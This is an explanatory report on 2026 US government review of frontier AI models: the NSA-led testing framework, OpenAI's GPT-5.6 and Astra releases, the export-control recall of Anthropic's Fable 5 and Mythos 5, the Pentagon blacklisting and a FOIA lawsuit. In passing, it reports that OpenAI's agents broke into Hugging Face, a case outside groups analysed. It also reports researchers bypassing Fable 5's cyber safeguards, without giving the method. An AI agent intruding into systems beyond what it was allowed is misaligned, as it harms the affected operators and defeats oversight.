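CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers when Trump signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft would largely extend this arrangement by adding coordination between agencies. The signed order goes further and moves the main decision to the NSA. It does not mention CAISI and gives its parent, the Commerce Department, only an advisory role through the director of NIST.

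The order does not end CAISI's agreements, which can also cover dangers outside the NSA's cyber benchmark. For example, the company Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and that the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might have harmful uses. A developer could therefore have CAISI examine a model for chemical risks while the NSA assesses its cyber capabilities. The agencies have not publicly explained how they divide the work or share results.

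CAISI is also small. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget in November at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had lost two directors since April, one of them within days, and had no permanent head. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

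Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Either way, the White House would gain influence over the civilian testers as well as the NSA's review.

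### What is known about the finished framework

In early July, officials were still negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines, and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that by late July the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and even whether the review was truly voluntary remained undecided.

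A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry partners would follow the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* adds that the official gave no details of the framework's contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, its testing metrics or when companies would begin using it.

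Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. Constantin also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of that review.

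Their absence matters because the process is poorly suited to their models. A developer of an open model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and alter the model. The developer can still give the government and trusted partners early access, but after publication it cannot withdraw the model or cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Early access may therefore be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The order makes no exception for open models, but it is unknown whether the framework does.

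Sacks has given the most specific account of which models the review covers. He said officials meant the order to apply only to models with a large jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, not to routine updates. The order contains no such limit, although a high threshold could have the same effect.

| Matter | On the public record | Reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The White House called the framework final on August 3 | When companies began using it |
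| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | The threshold, and whether any model has crossed it |
| Open models | The order makes no exception for them | How the framework treats them |
| Companies briefed | The White House announced a meeting with industry partners | Three large developers reportedly saw a draft |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | The criteria, and rules for partners abroad |

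On September 10 the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and civil-society groups had begun campaigning for its release. The administration's later announcements concerned other projects. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which according to Crowell & Moring has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On December 3 officials met with companies that had signed the September accord, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the review framework.

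### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of the government changing a release came in June, before the framework was finished. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote that it was doing so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders.

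Press reports describe tighter control than OpenAI's statement does. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that CEO Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned OpenAI against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Gorge News Center reported roughly 20 approved customers.

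The difference between these accounts matters because a developer that only informs the government about its partners still chooses them. Altman's public comment supports the press version. He said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The order provides only for joint selection, and only for covered frontier models. The Next Web (2026) called the launch the first by an American AI company under a government-managed access list, and a step beyond the order's voluntary review.

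OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI still had reason to cooperate, because Anthropic had taken two models offline two weeks earlier to comply with a government order. The preview therefore shows that officials could change a release by asking, but it is not evidence of what the finished framework does.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model, came after the framework was complete. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rating under its own safety framework is not a designation by the NSA director, and no such designation of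 Astra has become public.

Astra went through the government's review, which Altman called a "productive process" in the days before the release (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The phased rollout began on September 3 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Thirty days earlier was August 4, the day after the White House announced that the framework was final. A full 30-day review under the finished framework was therefore just possible, but neither OpenAI nor the government has said when the government got access or for how long.

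OpenAI released Astra with unusual restrictions. Only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, strengthened protections against misuse, and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. OpenAI presented these steps as its own decisions, and it had its own strong motive to take them after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

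The government may have asked for some of these restrictions, or it may have found nothing that OpenAI didn't already know. Altman's description of a "productive process" fits either possibility. Outsiders would need to know which safeguards OpenAI had planned before the review and which it changed afterward to tell the two apart. No public evidence shows that the finished framework changed the release or safeguards of any model.

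The review could still have improved security without changing Astra, if officials used their early access to the model to find and patch flaws in government networks before its release.

### The case for the design and the case against it

Speed is the design's clearest advantage. Agencies finished the framework within about 60 days, whereas under Biden's order the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule and never completed it. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework as models improve.

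The NSA also has experience that few civilian agencies can match. It specializes in studying software flaws and may know of attacks it cannot describe to a developer. Keeping the benchmark secret also has a technical advantage. Developers can train models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the models' scores then overstate their abilities. Scale AI's policy chief made this argument for withholding the questions in DualChem.

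Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach" that put critical infrastructure first. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a review has drawbacks, including later releases and government influence over who gets a model, but think the threat justifies them. They also argue that without a formal process, the government would still get access informally, on terms that change from case to case. The GPT-5.6 preview supports this argument, since officials restricted that model before they had finished any rules. But only a few companies have read the framework, so it solves this problem only for them.

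Critics object first to the lack of stated criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. There are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital network that fails to get access cannot tell whether it was unqualified or unknown to the officials. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear reasonable.

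The federation's article proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. Many of these centers' staff already work with classified material, and the centers do not rely on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. Publishing the partner criteria would be easier and would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

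The order also does not require anyone to announce that a review took place, what it found or whether the developer responded. Ball notes that even most of a developer's own staff lack security clearances and so cannot know whether the model they are training falls above a classified threshold.

Finally, no developer has to take part. Mondaq's analysis suggests participation may be close to mandatory in practice. That is probably true for OpenAI or Google, but much less true for a foreign laboratory, or for a small company that publishes open weights and sells nothing to the government. Such a developer could release a model as capable as Mythos without telling the government, and the order would give officials no power to stop the release. They would have to use another law, as they did with Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

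## The export control order against Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. According to a law-firm note in the National Law Review, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It is the main evidence for the argument that developers cannot safely refuse the voluntary review.

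### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account of the text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to transfer either model to any other country or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

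Although the letter did not bar Americans from using the models, Anthropic shut out all users within hours, saying it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. Its corporate customers would have struggled to check nationality too, because a company's internal software may pass a foreign employee's request to a model without that employee logging in to Anthropic's service.

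Access returned in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed barred. On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its other partners, although it no longer needed a license to do so.

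Anthropic made several promises along the way. Lutnick's final letter, as Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe it, said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- It will give agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
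- It will quickly tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These promises go further than Executive Order 14409, which asks only for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities and does not mention testing their safeguards. Anthropic describes some of the promises as a continuation of earlier work. Neither Lutnick's letters, as reported, nor Anthropic's post makes clear whether Commerce demanded any of the promises in return for lifting the export control order.

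### Whether the recall was justified

The government acted on a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes David Sacks's account that the flaw amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the Mythos model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a secondhand summary of press reports, adds that officials consulted the NSA about the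 findings before asking for a voluntary withdrawal. If these accounts are right, the order was a last resort after a milder request had failed, and each day of delay would have left a dangerous tool on public sale.

Anthropic disputes nearly every step. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only spoken evidence, and that the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

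Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so if one narrow bypass justifies a recall, no frontier model could stay on the market. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in a statute.

The disagreement is about how much the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked only what other public models can already do, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. But a recall made sense if it unlocked most of what Mythos 5 can do, even though the examples in Amazon's report looked ordinary. Outsiders would need the report to judge, and it appears not to have been published.

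Several facts that favor Anthropic come only from Anthropic:

- The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.
- Weaker models could do everything shown in Amazon's report.
- A new filter, which Anthropic built with the government's help, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
- CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

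Other sources support parts of the company's account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, and that the copy Bloomberg saw gave no reasons. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick, urging him to lift the restrictions. Their letter shows that many specialists thought the threat was overstated, but their opinion cannot replace a test of the bypass.

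The claim about CAISI is the most awkward for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If CAISI's staff did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, an emergency recall is hard to explain, unless they reached that view only after the order.

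The recall also disrupted defensive security work. It covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5, so organizations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks. The new filter blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which CyberScoop expects to make Fable 5 harder to use for defense.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The bureau normally controls a type of item by adding it to a public list. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

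Commerce instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public proposal or comment period. Kessler said such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

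The letter cited two authorities, and neither clearly fits the order. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order applied to people from every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The second authority, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

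The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as exporting it to that person's country. If the weights were controlled and Anthropic gave a copy to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, that would count as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

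An ordinary customer never receives the model's weights. She sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back. The main legal question in the case is whether Anthropic has exported anything to her, which depends on what Commerce can treat as the controlled item.

If the controlled item is the model's weights, export control law fits well, but the order would apply only to foreign employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein points out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

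The item might instead be the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably includes instructions for building a controlled cyber tool. But the letter required a license for the models themselves, and the Harvard essay notes that the letter named no controlled items that the models' answers would help anyone build.

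To justify the whole order, Commerce would have to show that using a hosted model is itself an export. According to Loveless in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the government's case is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will also cite distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign competitor can copy some of a model's abilities this way without access to the weights, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do so.

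The bureau's past positions count against this reading. It said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to recover something the customer never received. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. This suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such access, though legislatures also pass bills to remove doubt.

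Judging by the published arguments, Commerce has the weaker case. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The department could therefore still send another developer the same kind of letter.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Commerce was the second department to use a binding power against Anthropic in 2026, after the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted its $200 million contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful use", despite the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 3, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using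 them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that statute, holding that openly enforcing limits in a contract is neither sabotage nor subversion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

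On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found no link between the designation and Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces restrictions it dislikes.

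Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The majority noted that the company's valuation had nonetheless risen above $900 billion.

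| Question | Export control order | Designation upheld in September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Pentagon offices and contractors |
| What must they do? | Get a license before giving a foreign national either model | Stop using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work |
| Who can check? | Commerce | Pentagon offices, partly by asking contractors to certify compliance |
| What follows a breach? | Civil or criminal penalties | Liability under the contract |
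| How can it end? | Another letter from Commerce, or a court ruling | A Pentagon decision, or a court ruling |

Neither measure required Anthropic to protect its weights or control its agents. The Pentagon objected to restrictions that Anthropic would not remove, while Commerce objected to restrictions that it thought users could get around. Other developers could not infer from the two cases what security standard to meet.

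The Pentagon litigation also shows that doubts about the legal basis for a government action do little to help the affected company in the short run. Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling on the designations. Commerce's order took effect the day it arrived and ended before a court could have considered it carefully.

### Whether the threat makes the review compulsory

The most direct evidence of coercion is Kessler's testimony, which publicly linked the letters his bureau handles to a voluntary process. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" and could restrict models whose developers bypassed the process in Trump's June order. Fox Business also reports, citing multiple sources, that the government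 had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for that order.

At least one other developer, OpenAI, changed its plans in the same weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the action against Anthropic affected the whole industry, particularly OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 as a restricted preview two weeks later. But officials had also contacted OpenAI directly, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's experience influenced the change. No similar change by Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known.

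Anthropic's experience complicates the argument that testing with the government spares a developer from intervention. By the company's account, US officials were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Commerce barred the model three days after its release. Cooperation may have helped Anthropic get its models back sooner, since Lutnick credited its work with the government for "significant progress", but there is no uncooperative developer to compare it with.

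Officials would answer that Anthropic stopped cooperating when it mattered, on the day they asked it to withdraw the model. The formal review also did not exist then; agencies finished the framework seven weeks later. But the government has not publicly promised better treatment to developers that complete the review. Kessler threatened companies that stay out of it without giving any assurance to those that take part.

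The threat of an order therefore makes it risky to refuse a direct request from officials. It is a weaker reason to volunteer for early testing, because testing may reveal problems before launch but does not rule out an order afterward.

Developers may also doubt that the threat applies to them. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth had celebrated the order. A competitor would have less to fear if it saw the order as part of a feud with Anthropic rather than as a response to dangerous capabilities.

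An export order does the most damage to a company that sells a hosted model to millions of people worldwide and cannot tell which of them are foreign. A developer that verifies its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans. The Harvard essay notes that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, so a letter might not restrict a model whose weights the developer has already published for anyone to download.

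## The campaign to publish the review framework

A Commerce Department official warned developers not to bypass the new government review, but few people outside the government and the companies it briefed can read the rules. In September 2026, twenty-eight organizations asked Trump to publish the review framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them. Neither appears to have obtained the text. But the lawsuit made the government list the records it is withholding, and that list is some of the best evidence so far of how the review works in practice.

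### One letter with 28 signatories

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump that the review framework "must be public". They sent copies to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the leaders of both parties in Congress. The signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and an association of voice actors.

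The next day, CBS News reported on a letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, without mentioning any other signatories. It was almost certainly the same letter. According to Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, the center organized the coalition with Americans for Responsible Innovation, and its name is second on the list of signatories.

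The groups asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" to be published. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. To refuse the request, the White House would have to explain why redacting those portions would not be enough.

The range of signatories is understandable because groups can support publication without agreeing on what the rules should be. A group that distrusts regulation may expect the text to show officials overreaching, while a consumer group may expect it to show them asking too little of developers.

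The White House has said little in reply. On August 3, an unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) could not determine whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. It quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

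### What has leaked

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with its lawsuit, summarizes an August 4 Axios report on some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from several people briefed on White House meetings. According to that report, the framework covers only closed-source models whose advanced capabilities might threaten national security, but does not clearly define either "advanced" or the kind of threat.

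During the 30-day review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. The model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs every access, and officials from several parts of the administration would examine it.

If that is accurate, the framework goes further than Executive Order 14409, which doesn't require developers to protect their weights. Restricting and logging access would make it harder for an employee to steal the weights, at least for a month. The text would show whether the lockout applies to all of a developer's staff and what happens if the developer finds an urgent flaw during the review, neither of which is clear from the leak.

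### Whether the public should know how officials read their powers

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that officials have not named a statute that authorizes either the review or GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

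The government needs no special statute to ask a company to cooperate, so if the review is as voluntary as the order describes, silence about its legal basis proves nothing. But in that case, the framework's text should show that a developer can refuse. A clause that threatened a developer with an export restriction for releasing a model on the twentieth day would need a legal basis, and nobody can rule out such a clause without seeing the text.

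The administration could also defend withholding legal advice, as it has in another case. Two watchdog groups, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and American Oversight, had requested a memo by then-Attorney General Pam Bondi on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. The Justice Department refused in November 2026, citing presidential privilege among other grounds. *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that this was "standard procedure" for memos in which cabinet secretaries advise the president.

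That privilege is justified because lawyers will write less candid advice if they expect it to be published. The privilege is much better suited to Bondi's memo than to the review framework, which sets out a process for companies to follow. Officials could name the statute or constitutional power they rely on and still keep their lawyers' memos private.

### Whether outsiders can judge tests they cannot see

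In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the review to bank supervision, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. A Semafor columnist drew a similar comparison with medicines and cars, which governments do not approve by secret methods.

The Hugging Face intrusion adds some urgency to the case for publication. Within about six weeks of it, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy pointed out that the evaluators working on this failure cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it, so safeguards that developers build now might duplicate the government's requirements or conflict with them. Protect Democracy's memorandum also cites an essay by Jake Taylor, whom it identifies as the founding director of CAISI.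 Taylor argued for public, standardized testing tools and thought trusted, independent standards were worth the risk of disclosure.

The Semafor columnist nonetheless defended the secrecy. In his view, the government has no finished method to hide yet. He compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to make safe. He argued that the review for now mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that a government would want to keep that private anyway.

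The point about cyber capabilities is the stronger of the two, because a detailed test shows which attacks officials think a model might manage, and so where they think defenses are weak. Publication would also let developers train on the questions. The point about immaturity is weaker, because a government can publish a provisional procedure and revise it, and outside criticism probably helps most while a procedure is still easy to change.

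The lawsuit would not expose the tests. Protect Democracy has said that it does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and lawyers at Wilson Sonsini likewise treat the benchmark and the voluntary program as separate. If the suit succeeds, outsiders may learn who conducts the review and what a developer must do with the results, but they still won't be able to judge whether the benchmark is any good.

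### Whether unpublished criteria invite favoritism

Early access to a covered frontier model is worth money because a security company that gets the model a month before its competitors can find flaws that they will miss. The government helps decide who gets early access.

Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration deserves particular suspicion because it has set companies against one another for favorable treatment and retaliated against AI companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a federal judge found unconstitutional retaliation, supports the claim of retaliation. Protect Democracy also asked whether some foreign governments might get access through influence rather than need.

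One complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company that had already lost access to a model and had sued over the export control order in June. Speaking for the company in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026) stated that about 100 organizations reportedly receive covered models before release. Legion doesn't know whether its competitors are among them and has no way to apply.

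The government answers that the names of trusted partners come from developers' confidential customer lists. Developers have good reason to keep those lists from their rivals. Publishing the names would also show a hostile intelligence service which organizations to break into to use a powerful unreleased model. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* tells developers that the order's confidentiality protections will be critical if they want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests.

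This is a good reason to withhold partners' names, but not the criteria for choosing them. Officials could announce that a partner must operate critical infrastructure, employ a security team of a certain size and accept monitoring of its use, without letting anyone work out the customer list. They could also publish the number of partners in each industry, so that a reporter could ask, for example, why 40 banks had access but only two hospitals did.

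Published criteria would make favoritism easier to detect but would not end it, since officials can interpret a phrase such as "critical infrastructure" broadly to benefit a friend. The criteria also would not have helped Legion, which lost access in June because of the export control order, seven weeks before the review framework was complete.

### Whether secrecy favors large companies

The coalition warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and jointly submitted edits to it, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left out smaller companies and open-source developers.

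In statements for the lawsuit, two investors described how secret rules affect new companies. Tom Chavez argued that such rules favor incumbents because startups have no government-relations departments (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026). Griff Bohm of Juniper Ventures said investors can price a known regulatory regime, even a burdensome one, but not an "unknowable" one. He invests in companies that check the safety and compliance of AI systems. These companies sell proof that a model meets a standard, so they need to know what the standard is.

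However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that reviewed the draft. Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, said the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. A small developer that the review doesn't cover has no rules to learn and avoids a wait of up to 30 days, so the main burden falls on the companies accused of benefiting from the framework.

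The claim is therefore too broad. It is weakest for developers of open models, if the review does exclude them, although they may still want to know whether the exemption will last. It is stronger for a startup whose closed model is approaching the threshold. The startup may have to rearrange a launch at short notice, while OpenAI has known the procedure since July. The claim also applies to Bohm's companies, which cannot build a product around a specification that only the largest developers have read.

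The investors have a financial interest in the outcome, and the passages in Protect Democracy's memorandum don't measure any loss. Chavez said his firm was about to finance two new AI companies, so uncertainty had not stopped him from investing. The jointly submitted edits are more troubling because three competitors helped shape the rules for their own products. Outsiders need both the draft and the final text to tell whether those edits fixed technical mistakes or weakened the review.

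### Whether Congress, states and allies need the text

The coalition argued that members of Congress need the framework as they consider turning parts of it into law. Protect Democracy argued that Congress was deciding whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 without knowing how GOLD EAGLE works. The clearinghouse relies on the act, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a senior official had said that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension.

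California state senator Josh Becker makes a similar complaint in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026). He was considering a bill on AI standards that covers cybersecurity, model theft, and models that act autonomously, all of which the federal framework may also address. He said the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Federal officials have also suggested that federal policy may preempt state AI laws, so California could be writing a law that conflicts with a document its legislators aren't allowed to read. Axios reported that US allies had also been waiting to see the framework.

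Officials can answer that none of these readers needs the text published online. They could brief congressional committees behind closed doors and send allied governments a copy through confidential channels. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. This answer is good if officials have actually shown the text to Congress and the allies, but no such briefing is publicly known, and Protect Democracy states in its complaint that Congress has not seen the rules. The answer also works poorly for state legislatures, which debate and amend their bills in public and could hardly explain an amendment by citing a document they must keep secret.

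The deadlines were a weaker reason to publish the framework than the underlying arguments. California's constitution bars most bills from passing after August 31 in an even-numbered year, so the votes Becker hoped to inform had probably ended the day before Protect Democracy sued. Congress was already considering a short extension of the 2015 act. But both legislatures will return to these subjects.

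### The lawsuit

Under FOIA, an agency normally has 20 business days to answer a request. A requester can ask for faster treatment if its main activity is informing the public and the matter is urgent, and the agency then has ten days to decide whether to expedite. The law has nine exemptions. An agency that uses one must still release "any reasonably segregable portion" of the record, according to the rule quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. This means whatever remains useful after the agency deletes the exempt parts, except material "inextricably intertwined" with them.

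If the requester sues, the agency normally has to justify its decisions in a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 case), which lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. A judge can then examine the records privately and order their release.

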